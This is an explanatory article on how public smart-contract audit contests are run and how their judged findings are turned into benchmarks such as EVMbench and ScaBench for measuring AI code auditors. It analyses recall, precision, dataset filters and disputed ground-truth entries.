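# Testing AI code auditors against public security contests: ground truth, severity and comparable detection rates

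## How a public audit contest turns bug reports into paid findings

A public audit contest is a time-limited competition in which many independent researchers search the same code for security bugs and share a prize pool for the valid ones. Most of these contests cover smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The organisers usually publish the results, leaving a large public record of bugs that specialists found and judges confirmed. Researchers now use this record to test AI auditors. An AI auditor is a language model that reads code and reports security bugs, plus its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, instructions and steps to follow. In the usual test, evaluators give the AI auditor the code from a past contest and count how many of the published bugs it reports.

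Most of this work takes place on the Ethereum blockchain, where developers write smart contracts mainly in a language called Solidity. *PoCo* (2025), a paper on generating exploits automatically, explains that nobody can modify a contract's code after deployment. A contract for lending or exchanging tokens holds its users' deposits and carries out any instruction its code permits. An attacker who finds a flaw can therefore empty it in minutes, and there is no bank to stop or reverse the payment. Developers therefore usually commission a security audit, a review of the code before deployment, and fix what the reviewers find.

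A conventional audit puts two or three auditors on the code, while a bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a flaw. Tong's *Choosing an Audit Competition* describes the contest as a hybrid of the two, with the fixed period and fixed cost of an audit and the open participation of a bounty.

### One contest from start to finish

Code4rena was the largest contest platform until it announced its closure in May 2026, and its archive supplies much of the data for tests of AI auditors. A contest there began with a sponsor, the project that wanted its code reviewed. According to Code4rena's *Scout's honor, audit edition*, specialists called scouts first assessed the number of source lines, the library dependencies, the external calls and the timelocks (built-in delays before an action takes effect) to work out a suitable contest length and reward. The sponsor could raise the prize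 pool to attract more and better researchers. Sponsors had to hand over all code and documentation at least two business days before the start, and the code became public in most cases, according to Code4rena's *Sponsors*.

The sponsor also set the scope, meaning the exact files under review, and listed the known issues, which were bugs already on record that would earn no payment. In Code4rena's last period, Zellic, the security firm that owned the platform, ran its own AI auditor, V12, on the code of every contest. Under Code4rena's *Submission guidelines*, V12's findings counted as known issues.

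Then the submission phase opened. Code4rena said it typically lasted one to three weeks. *Understanding Inconsistent State Update Vulnerabilities in Smart Contracts* (2025), which drew on 352 Code4rena contests between April 2021 and October 2024, reports three to seven days. Contests may have grown longer over the years. By either figure, participants typically had no more than three weeks to understand an unfamiliar system.

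Anyone could register. Participants, whom Code4rena called wardens, filed each high- or medium-severity bug as a separate submission and put the low-severity ones in a single report. For Solidity code they normally had to attach a proof of concept, a runnable test that triggers the bug. The platform limited submissions to reduce spam, including spam from language models. A newcomer could file one per contest, or two after an identity and tax check, even if they had found more serious bugs. A warden with at least 40% of earlier high- and medium-severity submissions found valid could file ten, or any number after the same check.

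A single judge, paid from the prize pool, ruled on the submissions. Judges had to have competed in at least three Code4rena contests and found at least three high-severity bugs. The judge decided whether each submission was valid, in scope and of sufficient quality, and how severe the bug was. The judge also grouped submissions that had the same root cause, meaning the fault whose repair removes the bug, and each group became one finding. Sponsors could argue their view, but the judge made the final decision.

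Code4rena's rules allowed a judge to reject a technically correct report if its proof was weak or its author had plainly overstated the severity. If no other participant had made a better case for the same bug, it did not appear in the paid results. The published high and medium findings therefore include only bugs that someone found and demonstrated to a judge's satisfaction, not all the bugs in the code.

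For 48 hours after the judge's preliminary rulings, the sponsor and any identity-checked participant who had submitted something could dispute them. They could clarify their original evidence but not add to it, and most could comment only on their own submissions. Before January 2026, only participants with senior status could dispute rulings. After the 48 hours, the judge's decisions were final. Contests on live code skipped the dispute stage by default because open discussion could have tipped off attackers.

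The platform then divided the pool by severity and by the number of people who had reported each finding. Its published accounts for one ordinary contest, on a project called Numoen in January 2023, list a pool of 50,000 USDC, a token pegged to the dollar. Of this, 42,500 went to one high-severity and six medium-severity findings, shared among eleven participants. The only person to report the high-severity bug received about 17,600 for it, while five people who reported the same medium-severity bug received between 533 and 693 each. The finder of the high-severity bug also reported two medium-severity bugs, and received about half the entire pool in total.

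Finally, Code4rena published a report of the valid findings, usually with all the submissions, including rejected ones. Sponsors could ask for privacy, so the public archive does not cover every contest.

Sherlock, the other platform whose results often appear in AI tests, followed the same outline with a few differences. Sherlock's *Security Expert Guide* (2022) told newcomers that only medium and high bugs earned money, whereas Code4rena also paid for the best reports of low-severity bugs. The guide also said that Sherlock's in-house judges would rule on submissions and that a lead researcher would receive a guaranteed $10,000 per audit week. The lead also had duties outside the contest. Sherlock's *Audits for Protocol Teams* describes a senior reviewer who stays with the project from scoping the code to checking the fixes.

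### How large the contests are

Code4rena reported an average of more than 100 researchers per contest. API Evangelist, a directory of web services, gives totals for the platform's five years: more than 512 audits, over 16,600 researchers and 26,898 findings, of which 1,607 were high severity. That is about three high-severity findings per contest and more than fifty findings of all kinds, though the latter figure probably includes low-severity bugs or duplicates.

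Tong gives two examples of how such counts can mislead. One platform advertised 248 high-severity findings from a $60,000 contest. A contest with that prize pool usually covers about 3,000 lines of code, so the claim would mean one high-severity bug in every twelve lines. Tong concludes that the count includes duplicates and probably invalid reports. Another platform advertised 573 participants for a $1.2 million contest, but its leaderboard showed only 58 people with a valid finding. An advertised participant count may include everyone who clicked a button to join. Tong was writing for Code4rena's owner and had a commercial reason to deflate rivals' numbers, but the comparison with the leaderboard doesn't depend on trusting Tong.

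Even the participants who found bugs often found the same ones. Consensys Diligence's *Diving deep into Audit Contests Analytics and Economics* used about three years of Code4rena reports to compute, for each contest, the smallest group of participants who together found every bug in the results. The average number of successful participants almost doubled over the period, but the size of this smallest group stayed the same. The firm called both trends statistically significant, but its test supports only the finding that the group's size stayed flat. For the number of successful participants, the test merely failed to rule out a drift (p = 0.22). Removing the most skilled participants hurt the results most, though the firm still saw some value in the long tail of other participants.

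No sponsor could have hired only the few essential participants, because nobody knows who they are until the contest ends. The analysis also helps interpret tests of AI auditors, because a contest's list of findings is the combined work of several people. An AI auditor that reported every finding on the list would have matched the group rather than any one expert.

Prize pools vary more than the number of participants. Many contests offered around $50,000 or $60,000. In 2024 the blockchain project zkSync put up $1.1 million on Code4rena, and one researcher won more than $500,000 of it, according to Runtime Verification's *On The Limitations of Audit Competitions*. Another project, Blast, announced $1.2 million. *SPECA* (2026), a paper on auditing several implementations of one specification, reports a $2 million pool for a four-week contest on Ethereum's Fusaka upgrade. Participants filed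 366 submissions on eleven client programs, the software that runs the Ethereum network, and 101 of the submissions (28%) were valid.

### Why evaluators use the results, and what they measure

The alternative to contest data is usually a set of small example programs with bugs that somebody planted or labelled afterwards. Contest code is real software that a team was about to use to handle money. Many people have searched it independently, each with a financial reason to find what the others missed, and someone other than the finder has ruled on every claim. *On the Shoulders of Giants* (2026), which builds a dataset from Code4rena reports, calls them an ideal source because they are independently validated, labelled by severity and public. *Understanding Inconsistent State Update Vulnerabilities in Smart Contracts* goes further and treats Code4rena as the only suitable source for its purpose,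 adding that the platform's bugs are typically hard for automatic tools to find. Both papers base their case on how the contests are run, and a good procedure makes errors in the list of bugs less likely but doesn't establish the error rate.

Evaluators score the AI auditor against the list of accepted findings, which serves as the ground truth. They measure recall, also called the detection rate, which is the share of those findings that the auditor reports, and precision, which is the share of its reports that are valid.

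Suppose the ground truth holds 10 findings and the AI auditor files 8 reports. A matcher, the person or model that compares the reports with the list, decides that 4 of them each describe a different finding. Then

- recall = 4 / 10 = 40%
- measured precision = 4 / 8 = 50%

The other four reports count as false alarms only because they match nothing on the list, so measured precision can be lower than true precision. If one of the four describes a real bug that every contestant missed, the true precision is 5 / 8, or 62.5%.

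An AI auditor can also enter a contest while it is running, and judges then rule on its reports directly. *Shuttle* (2026), a paper on an automated auditing workflow, describes one such entry in a public contest that ended in November 2026. The judges accepted 78 of the workflow's 84 submissions, a precision of 92.9%. The workflow placed third among the 896 researchers who submitted reports.

The workflow's recall within the same contest depends on which findings the denominator includes. It reported 6 of the 8 high-severity findings (75%), 34 of the 72 high and medium findings that counted for the ranking (47%), and 74 of the 452 confirmed findings across all severities (16%).

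### Whether contests still run in late 2026

In 2024 the security firm Runtime Verification counted five main contest platforms (Code4rena, Sherlock, Immunefi, Codehawks and Cantina), with ten contests running at once. The firm worried that there were too many contests, because a leading researcher cannot study ten projects properly and some contests might attract only beginners.

Code4rena, the largest of the five, announced on 13 May 2026 that it would cease operations after completing its running contests, according to ThreatCluster's *Immunefi Takes Over Code4rena's Clients After Platform Shutdown*. Zellic had bought it in 2024. Immunefi agreed to help move Code4rena's customers to its platform, but TodayOnChain's *Immunefi to absorb Code4rena bug bounty customers after shutdown decision* refers specifically to bug bounties. These do not produce the same kind of record as contests, because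 a bounty has no closing date after which a judge settles a complete list of findings for one version of the code.

Sherlock's position is less clear. In documentation dated January 2026, it listed audit contests among its six core services. On 19 August it launched Audit Engine, in which general-purpose language models, specialised AI auditors and human researchers all review the same code. Sherlock wrote then that the new format "sits alongside" its contests. By October, however, Sherlock's documentation index had put the contest pages under the web path "audit-contests-deprecated-replaced-by-audit-engine" and given Audit Engine its own section.

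A folder name is weaker evidence than an announcement. The same folder holds an old page on collaborative audits, which are private reviews by a chosen team, and Sherlock still sells those. But the index has a current section for collaborative audits and none for contests. Between August and October, Sherlock most likely stopped treating contests as a main product and began steering customers towards Audit Engine. It is unclear whether it would still run a contest for a sponsor who asked.

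If Audit Engine replaces contests, the ground truth for testing AI auditors would consist partly of bugs that AI auditors found and an AI system approved. Sherlock reports that Audit Engine's first large engagement, on Polygon's Heimdall v2 software, had a guaranteed reward pool of over $100,000, involved more than 20 AI auditors and produced 217 valid findings. The company runs the submissions through its own AI judging system, then gives the client the findings and a comparison of the participants. Outside evaluators could use this data only where the client and Sherlock chose to publish it.

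Contests still take place, however. The *Shuttle* workflow competed in one with a $50,000 pool, the same size as the pool for the Numoen contest almost four years earlier. That contest ended with 72 scored high and medium findings, compared with seven for Numoen. The paper does not name the project or the platform, so other evaluators cannot use it to find the code and repeat the test.

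## How contest reports become a ground truth for testing AI

A contest platform publishes its report so that the sponsor can fix the bugs and the public can see what the reviewers found. An evaluator testing an AI auditor needs the code as it stood during the contest and a list of its bugs, in a form that a program can use for scoring. Turning the report into a test takes a series of choices, most of which make the test easier or harder, so two teams can start from the same reports and get very different detection rates for the same AI auditor.

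Researchers used Code4rena's reports before AI auditors existed. The 2023 Web3Bugs study sorted bugs from Code4rena contests by whether the automatic tools of the time could find them. *PROMFUZZ* (2025), a paper on a bug-finding tool, says existing tools miss over 80% of exploitable bugs, citing an earlier study that is most likely Web3Bugs. Most of these are functional bugs, where the code runs as written but breaks the project's business logic. *SmartInv* (2024) surveyed bugs that earned bounties between September 2021 and May 2023 and found that 81% were functional. Tools that look for fixed code patterns cannot find such bugs, which helps explain why contest reports became a popular test once language models could read code.

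Four datasets recur in this work. OpenAI and the crypto investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench in February 2026. ScaBench is an open-source collection from three contest platforms. *On the Shoulders of Giants* introduced the GiAnt corpus. Zellic, which owns Code4rena, assembled a set of 14 contest projects that its competitors now also use.

### Collecting the reports

Platforms and audit firms publish reports as web pages, Markdown files or PDFs, with differing layouts and severity labels. For *SCAR* (2026), Qasse, Tseng and colleagues wrote a separate parser for each of four providers and a central configuration file that maps the providers' severity labels to one scale. Their dataset holds 386 Code4rena reports with 6,980 findings. *Tailored Prompts, Targeted Protection* (2026) used a program to extract commit hashes, repository links and bug descriptions from the PDFs of professional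 audits, and collected 2,874 projects.

Building such a dataset by hand is slow. *On the Shoulders of Giants* reports that an earlier dataset, DAppSCAN, took 22 people a total of 44 person-months to cover 1,199 audit reports. The GiAnt corpus cost about $600 in model fees. With automation, however, nobody reads most of the entries before they become the standard for judging an AI auditor.

The choice of contests affects an AI auditor's score. *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (2026), which presents an AI auditor called Heimdallr, uses the 30 Sherlock contests with the highest rewards since the start of 2025. Because the rewards are high, the lists of bugs from these contests are probably more complete than average. The projects are probably also larger and more carefully written. The same AI auditor could therefore score lower on this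 set than on ordinary contests.

### Recovering the code that the participants saw

Sponsors fix the reported bugs after a contest, so the latest version of a repository usually lacks them. An AI auditor tested on that version would score zero for correctly reporting none of them. Evaluators therefore need the exact commit (saved version) that the contest participants reviewed. ScaBench stores the commit hash for each project and supplies a script that downloads that version. A listing on GitHub gives the audit commit for 20 of EVMbench's repositories.

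A project's name is not enough to identify the code. *The AI Auditor Arena*, a smaller benchmark of ten Code4rena contests by the security firm Zealynx, lists a project called Basin with one high-severity and twelve medium-severity findings. Zellic's set also contains Basin, from a contest in July 2024, with two high-severity findings. Basin most likely went through more than one contest. An evaluator who paired the code from one contest with the findings from another would get a meaningless score.

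The repository also contains test files, mock contracts and third-party libraries that the contest did not cover. GiAnt skipped the folders that usually hold them. Evaluators can direct the AI auditor by giving it the list of files in scope. Without the list, it may analyze files outside the scope, and any real bug it reports there matches nothing in the ground truth.

The amount of code the model has to search makes a far larger difference. In GiAnt's detection test, the model receives a code sample taken from a finding and decides whether it is vulnerable. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, recognised 87% of the vulnerable samples. EVMbench gives the AI auditor a whole repository. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) tested 26 combinations of model, scaffold and settings on it, and the best, which used the much newer Claude Opus 4.6, found 47.5% of the bugs. The two tests also differ in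 severities and scoring, but the older model surely scored higher mainly because someone had already located the suspicious code for it.

ScaBench publishes baseline results that fall between these extremes. GPT-5 analysed every file in each project separately. It had to search the whole codebase but could not follow a bug from one file into another, so it would probably find more with access to the full repository.

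### Choosing severities and counting findings

EVMbench keeps only high-severity findings that lead to a loss of funds. Zealynx keeps high- and medium-severity findings, while GiAnt includes everything down to gas optimisations, which are suggestions for making the code cheaper to run and don't concern security. Restricting the list to high-severity findings doesn't necessarily make a test harder, because severity measures harm, and a severe bug can be easy to spot, such as a missing permission check on a withdrawal function. But it does shorten the list, so an AI auditor gets no credit for reporting a genuine medium-severity bug.

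The number of findings also depends on how the builder separates one finding from the next. SCAR and GiAnt both use nearly all of Code4rena's public reports, so their counts can be compared.

| Severity | SCAR | GiAnt |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1,054 | 1,048 |
| Medium | 2,560 | 2,443 |
| Low and non-critical | 3,366 | 1,505 |
| Gas optimisation | no category | 2,715 |

The counts of high and medium findings agree to within 5%, but SCAR has more than twice as many findings below medium severity. Participants filed their low-severity bugs together, so each parser had to split them into individual findings. A recall figure that includes low-severity findings therefore depends on how the parser split them, while one limited to high and medium findings depends mostly on how the contest judge separated the bugs.

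Even for serious bugs, splitting or merging findings can change the score. Suppose a contest lists ten findings, three of which come from one fault in a shared function. An AI auditor reports that fault once and finds nothing else. If the matcher counts that report as a match for all three, recall is 3 / 10, or 30%. If the matcher matches each report to only one finding, recall is 1 / 10, or 10%. If the builder had merged the three findings beforehand, recall would be 1 / 8, or 12.5%.

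### Writing the descriptions

Each entry in the ground truth needs a description for the matcher to compare with the AI auditor's report. ScaBench stores a severity, a title and a detailed explanation for every finding. EVMbench gives its matcher the original description of the bug.

The level of detail in a ground-truth entry determines how much an AI auditor has to get right. If the entry contains only a title such as "users can lose rewards", a vague report about rewards might pass. An entry that identifies the function, the faulty line and the steps of an attack lets the matcher reject a report that names the right function but misdescribes the problem. Contest reports vary in detail because different participants wrote them, so a benchmark that copies their wording can be stricter on some bugs than on others.

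### Packaging the code and removing the answers

A test of detection alone needs only source files, but if the AI auditor also has to repair or attack the code, the contracts must compile and run. Each EVMbench task therefore has its own Docker container, an isolated package with the code and all the software it depends on. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes adapting existing exploit tests and deployment scripts and writing the missing ones by hand. Paradigm's *Introducing EVMbench* adds that each task comes with an "answer key", which verifies that it can be solved.

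This work improves the ground truth, because a bug with a working exploit is much harder to dispute than one with only a written argument. It also limits the selection to bugs that someone managed to reproduce in a small test environment. Bugs that depend on several blockchains or on exact timing are difficult to include, and OpenAI says EVMbench's exploit tasks can't handle either kind.

Contest reports are public, so an AI auditor with a search tool could look up the project's name and read the answers. EVMbench's containers have no internet access, which prevents this. Heimdallr can search the web for recent incidents when it identifies a contract as derived from a known project. A fair test of such a system on past contests has to block the contest reports and any site that copies them.

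The repository can also contain answers. If the builder copies it with its full version history, the AI auditor may be able to read the later commits that fixed the bugs. Removing everything after the audit commit prevents this.

A model without web access may still have been trained on the contest reports. EVMbench's files carry a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers recognise the files and exclude them from future training data. OpenZeppelin (2026), a security firm that reviewed the benchmark, points out that the string cannot do this for the contest reports themselves, which were already public.

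### What EVMbench contains

EVMbench has 40 tasks, one for each audited repository. Most descriptions give a total of 120 vulnerabilities, but OpenAI's announcement page gives 117 and doesn't explain the difference. Peng and colleagues note that two versions of the original paper have slightly different figures. They use 120, as does *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (September 2026). The choice of total has a small effect on scores, since an AI auditor that finds 57 bugs scores 47.5% out of 120 and 48.7% out of 117.

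Sources also disagree about where the bugs came from. Peng and colleagues write that all 120 come from Code4rena reports. OpenAI says that most come from open contests and several from the security review of Tempo, a payments blockchain. Paradigm also mentions custom tasks from unreleased contracts. The GitHub listing labels Tempo repositories as Code4rena audits, which may explain the disagreement. If the Tempo bugs did not go through an open contest, they lack the independent search and public judging that make contest findings attractive. The four high-severity entries that OpenZeppelin considers invalid are all from Tempo, though OpenZeppelin reviewed only the most recent part of the dataset.

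The repositories in the GitHub listing are dated from July 2023 to January 2026. Peng and colleagues estimate that about 36 of the 40 contests ended before August 2025.

AI auditors can attempt the tasks in three modes:

- In detect mode, the AI auditor reads the repository and writes an audit report. A language model acts as the matcher and decides for each known bug whether the report describes it. The score is recall.
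- In patch mode, it edits the code. The original tests must still pass, and the tests that exploit the bug must now fail.
- In exploit mode, it attacks contracts on a local test blockchain. A program replays its transactions and checks whether the money moved.

The detect task is narrower than an ordinary audit. In *AuditAgent on EVMBench* (2026), the security firm Nethermind, which ran its own AI auditor on all 40 repositories, explains that the instructions limit the search to loss-of-funds bugs and require the AI auditor to write its report in a single run. The limit to loss-of-funds bugs makes the search easier than it was for the contest's participants, who didn't know in advance which kinds of bug the judges would accept. However, most participants had days or weeks to search.

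OpenAI also scores detection by the reward the contest paid for each bug, which gives more weight to bugs that few people found. An AI auditor that reports only the obvious bugs would score lower on rewards than on recall.

Exploit mode covers a much smaller set, 24 vulnerabilities in 16 tasks. An AI auditor earns partial credit according to the fraction of the target funds it drains. The test blockchain starts without the surrounding contracts of the real Ethereum network, so the builders sometimes had to write simplified substitutes. Help Net Security's *Open-source benchmark EVMbench tests how well AI agents handle smart contract exploits* stresses that this design lets anyone rerun an attack and get the same outcome. But it also makes the test less realistic, since a real attacker has to deal with the rest of the network and can also make use of it.

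EVMbench has only 40 repositories, with an average of three bugs each, and its tasks vary widely in difficulty. In tests by Peng and colleagues, all 26 configurations solved a task based on the project Canto, but none found either of the two bugs in the project Sequence. Replacing a few repositories could therefore noticeably change the average score.

### Filters that remove clean code

ScaBench's main dataset contains 31 projects from contests on Code4rena, Cantina and Sherlock between August 2024 and August 2025. The projects have 555 vulnerabilities, 114 of them high or critical. That is about 18 findings per project, six times as many as in EVMbench, mainly because ScaBench keeps the lower severities.

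Its builders started from a larger collection and ran a filter. A project stays in the dataset only if

- it has at least five vulnerabilities,
- at least one of them is high or critical,
- its repository is still accessible, and
- its data are complete and valid.

The project's documentation describes this step as a way to remove low-value projects. This makes sense for measuring recall, because a contest with no findings has nothing to detect, and one with two findings can only produce a recall of 0%, 50% or 100%.

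ScaBench's filter also removes code that reviewers found to be in good condition. For example, the Ethena contest in Zealynx's benchmark, which ended with four medium-severity findings and no high-severity ones, would fail the filter. Every project that passes has at least one serious bug, so a program that reported a serious bug in every project without reading the code would be right about all 31.

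An AI auditor's behaviour on sound code matters to its users because many developers will run it on code that has already been reviewed. Suppose it files ten reports on every project, and four are valid on projects with serious bugs but none are valid on clean projects. A benchmark that excludes clean projects would measure a precision of 40%. If half of the projects users run it on are clean, their overall precision is 20%.

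EVMbench and Zellic's set have the same gap, because each of their projects has at least one high-severity finding. Ethena is the closest to a clean project in any of these benchmarks, and it still had four bugs that earned rewards. A contest with no serious findings is evidence, though not proof, that the code has no serious bugs, because dozens of people searched it for money. Evaluators could include such contests and count how many serious bugs an AI auditor reports in them.

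Requiring accessible code excludes contests whose sponsors later took their repositories offline, perhaps because the project failed or the company prefers secrecy. The effect of excluding them is less predictable, because nobody has shown whether their code is better or worse than the code that remains.

### How GiAnt extracts findings with a language model

The GiAnt corpus began with 388 Code4rena reports from 2021 to 2025. Excluding those without public source code left 340 projects. The paper also describes running the pipeline on all 388 reports, but its token counts (21.3 million in total, 62,600 per report) imply that it ran on 340.

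A parser first used the headings to cut each report into individual findings. A language model, GPT-4o, then received the text of one finding together with the related discussion on GitHub. It copied out the faulty code, the proof of concept, the impact and the suggested fix. As *On the Shoulders of Giants* describes, each record then had to pass several checks:

1. A rule-based program compared the record with the report. If the report discussed a fix, for example, and the record had none, the model extracted that part again.
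2. Another program measured how much of the record's wording appeared in the original. The model was supposed to copy and not to summarise, so the pipeline treated an overlap below 0.6 as a sign of invention and discarded the record.
3. A language model acting as a judge graded the record for accuracy and completeness. A failed record went back for another extraction along with the judge's criticism. After three failures the pipeline deleted it.
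4. The pipeline located the full code in the repository, using links in the report where they existed and a model's guess at the file name where they did not. A model then rated from 1 to 5 how well the code fitted the description, and only ratings of 4 and 5 stayed in the dataset.

The resulting corpus has 7,711 entries. Of these, 2,715 are gas optimisations and 723 are non-critical remarks, which leaves 4,273 security findings of low severity or above.

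Two of the paper's authors checked a random sample of 400 entries against the original reports and gave them an average score of 4.76 out of 5. They agreed closely on the 50 entries both rated (Cohen's kappa was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). This is good evidence that the model copied the reports accurately. But the raters compared the entries only with the reports, so if a contest judge accepted a bug that does not exist, an accurate copy of that mistake would also score 5.

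The sample also came from entries that had passed all the checks, so it left out the deleted ones. Those matter because the fourth check probably removes some kinds of bug more often than others. When a bug arises from several contracts interacting, no single passage of code fits its description well, and a model is likely to give the match a low rating. If so, GiAnt overrepresents bugs that are visible in one place, which are also the easiest for an AI auditor to find.

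### Zellic's set of 14 protocols

In *Wake Arena*, Gattermayer, Převrátil and colleagues (2025) describe the Zellic set as 14 projects from past Code4rena and Sherlock contests with 94 high-severity findings. They work for Ackee Blockchain, a security firm that competes with Zellic, and call the set an industry standard. They used the contests' severity labels unchanged and acknowledge that some may be wrong.

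Zellic chose the projects and also sells V12, one of the AI auditors compared on the set. Zellic explains in *Introducing V12* that it tested V12 in live contests only on platforms other than Code4rena, partly because it owned Code4rena. The same conflict of interest could affect a benchmark, but V12 found fewer than half of the 94 bugs, so Zellic does not seem to have picked projects to favor it.

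A more serious problem is that the findings are unevenly distributed. The lending project Lend has 28 of the 94, and Crestal has one. An AI auditor that found every bug in Lend and nothing anywhere else would have a recall of 30%. In Gattermayer and colleagues' table, GPT-5 without a specialised scaffold found 24 of the 94 bugs, or 25.5%, but averaging its recall over the 14 projects, so that each counts equally, gives 41%. The average is higher because GPT-5 did badly on Lend (4 of 28) and Notional Exponent (0 of 11), which together hold 41% of the findings. Both figures are valid, so a published detection rate should come with the numbers for each project to let readers work out both.

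The Zellic set and EVMbench also overlap. Both include Basin, Phi, TraitForge, Virtuals and Munchables, although the Munchables versions may come from different contests. An AI auditor tested on one set has therefore already been tested on part of the other, so a good result on the second is weaker confirmation than it appears.

| Dataset | Contest dates | Projects | Findings | Severities | Scoring |
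|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVMbench | July 2023 to January 2026 | 40 | 120 (117 in one version) | High, loss of funds only | Recall judged by a model; tests for patches; replayed transactions for exploits |
| ScaBench | August 2024 to August 2025 | 31 | 555 | All, with 114 high or critical | A model matches reports to findings; unmatched reports count as false positives |
| GiAnt corpus | 2021 to 2025 | 340 | 7,711 | High, medium, low, non-critical, gas | Classification of code samples; a model grades written answers |
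| Zellic set | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 14 | 94 | High | Number of known bugs found |

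## Wrong, missing and excluded bugs in the ground truth

All four datasets take their findings from reports that judges or auditors had already settled. These findings can differ from the real bugs in the code in three ways. A finding may describe an attack that doesn't work, the contest's rules may have excluded a bug because an automated tool reported it first, or a bug may be missing because nobody found it.

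### Entries that describe no real bug

On 2 March 2026 OpenZeppelin published its review of EVMbench. Its researchers wanted code that was unlikely to be in the tested models' training data, so they read only the audits dated after August 2025. They concluded that four entries labelled high severity are invalid because the attacks do not work as described.

The easiest of the four to check concerns a contract for payment channels on the Tempo blockchain. A payer locks a deposit in the channel and signs vouchers, each stating the total that the recipient may have collected so far. When the channel closes, the contract does two subtractions:

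- payment still due = voucher total − amount already paid out
- refund to the payer = deposit − voucher total

Suppose the deposit is 100, the contract has already paid out 60, and someone presents an old voucher for 50. The first subtraction gives 50 − 60 = −10. Solidity's unsigned integers cannot be negative, and before version 0.8 a result below zero wrapped around to the top of the range. For a 256-bit integer, −10 became 2^256 − 10, an enormous payment. According to the benchmark entry, an attacker could use this underflow to drain the channel's deposit.

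Since version 0.8, however, the compiler has added a check to every ordinary subtraction. If the result would be negative, the transaction reverts, meaning the blockchain undoes all its effects. The Tempo contract requires version 0.8.20 or later, so the attacker gets nothing. The entry's proof of concept assumes the old behaviour.

Wraparound is still dangerous where the compiler's check doesn't apply. Zellic describes a $5 million theft from the exchange service 1inch in March 2025, which exploited an unchecked addition in inline assembly (low-level code embedded in a Solidity contract). A good AI auditor has to distinguish arithmetic that the compiler checks from arithmetic that it doesn't. An auditor that did so would lose a point on the Tempo entry that it could have gained by reporting an underflow at every subtraction.

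OpenZeppelin's objections to the other three entries are similar in kind:

- One entry describes reentrancy, where an attacker calls a function again before the first call has finished, to withdraw the same share of a pool repeatedly. Each nested call still deducts its amount from the attacker's balance at the end. If the total exceeds that balance, the subtraction underflows and the whole chain of calls reverts.
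- Another entry describes reusing a signed voucher on a different Tempo network. The contract mixes an identifier of the chain into the data that the payer signs, so the signature is not valid elsewhere.
- The last entry describes cancelling an exchange order twice for a double refund. The first cancellation erases the order's owner, and the function refuses to cancel an order without an owner. The contract never reuses order numbers either.

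OpenZeppelin sells audits and was preparing its own AI products, so it had something to gain from finding fault with a rival benchmark. But its objections refer to specific lines of code, and anyone can test them by compiling the contracts and running the attacks. OpenAI says it made sure the bugs in patch mode are exploitable, but it doesn't say this about detect mode, where a written description is enough for an entry to count.

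The four disputed entries have a limited effect on the overall score. An AI auditor that matches 57 of the 120 entries scores 47.5%. Without the disputed four, it would score 57 / 116, or 49.1%, if it had reported none of them, and 53 / 116, or 45.7%, if it had reported all of them. Two equally good AI auditors could differ by at most 4 / 120, about 3.3 percentage points, because of these entries. OpenZeppelin argues that four errors are enough to "reorder a leaderboard", which is true only for AI auditors already within a few points of each other.

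The error rate in the part that OpenZeppelin reviewed is more troubling. OpenZeppelin does not say how many entries it reviewed, but Peng and colleagues estimate that only about four of the repositories are recent enough. At three bugs each, those repositories would hold about a dozen entries, and the four invalid ones would be about a third of them.

Applying that rate to the rest of EVMbench would be a mistake, because all four entries come from the Tempo security review, not from an open contest. OpenZeppelin may be right to conclude that contest findings need expert review before they enter a benchmark, but none of its four examples is a contest finding. Nobody has yet published an error rate for the contest entries.

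Neither OpenAI nor Paradigm appears to have replied publicly. OpenAI's announcement gives a total of 117 without explanation. This could reflect a partial correction, but removing the four disputed entries would have left 116. Other evaluators still use the full list. In April 2026, a month after the review, Nethermind reported 67% recall for its AI auditor against all 120 entries. Until the benchmark's owners settle the dispute, evaluators can publish their scores both with and without the four entries.

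### Bugs that a machine reported first

A sponsor's list of known issues removes some real defects from a contest's results. Code4rena's *K2 audit details* (2026) give an example from a lending project whose contest began in April 2026. The sponsor declared that one kind of liquidation runs out of memory when it involves two or more assets, so no participant could earn anything by reporting this real limitation. An AI auditor that described it correctly would match nothing in the ground truth.

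Such lists are usually short, and the sponsor writes them by hand. Code4rena twice added a much larger source of exclusions by running automated tools on the code first and not paying people for bugs the tools had already found.

Code4rena scheduled bot races to start on 27 April 2023. Teams built programs that searched for bugs automatically, and a one-hour qualifying race selected the best 20. After that, the bots competed during the first hour of every contest. Code4rena set aside up to 10% of the prize pool for them and graded their reports A, B or C for quality, validity and thoroughness. The best report earned a 30% bonus and went to all participants as the official list of known issues. Once a bug was on that list, nobody could earn money for reporting it.

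The platform wanted to stop paying repeatedly for the same easy bugs. Code4rena (2024) said that the bot races greatly reduced duplicate submissions, which saved judges' time and left more of the prize pool for unusual findings. This is sensible for a sponsor, who receives both the bots' report and the participants' findings. But an evaluator who builds a ground truth from the contest report alone gets only the bugs that the bots did not report.

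It is unclear when the races stopped. Code4rena's *Kakarot audit details* (2024), for a contest that started in September 2024, still has a section headed "Automated Findings / Publicly Known Issues", but it lists only matters such as the owner's administrative powers, and the prize breakdown has no share for bots. Kakarot's main code is in Cairo, which few bots would have handled, so its sponsor may have skipped the race while others still held one.

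V12 then took over this role, and its findings also counted as known issues. Zellic (2025) dates V12's launch to 25 September 2025. Zellic intended the exclusion partly to discourage participants from submitting language model output.

One of V12's results on another platform illustrates what such a rule removes. In a contest on Cantina, V12 reported a bug that let an attacker take other users' unclaimed rewards. It was one of two high-severity bugs reported in the contest, and 69 of the 323 researchers submitted it too. If the contest had run on Code4rena under the V12 rule, the published list would have contained only the other high-severity bug. An AI auditor that found only the rewards bug would therefore detect 50% of the high-severity bugs on the Cantina list and 0% of those on the Code4rena list.

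The loss of easy bugs can be large even when several remain. Suppose a contest's participants would normally find 17 serious bugs, five of them easy, and an AI auditor reports four of the easy ones and three of the other 12.

| | Without exclusions | After a machine has removed the five easy bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Findings in the ground truth | 17 | 12 |
| Findings that the AI auditor matches | 7 | 3 |
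| Measured recall | 41% | 25% |

The four correct reports on easy bugs now also count as false alarms, so measured precision falls as well.

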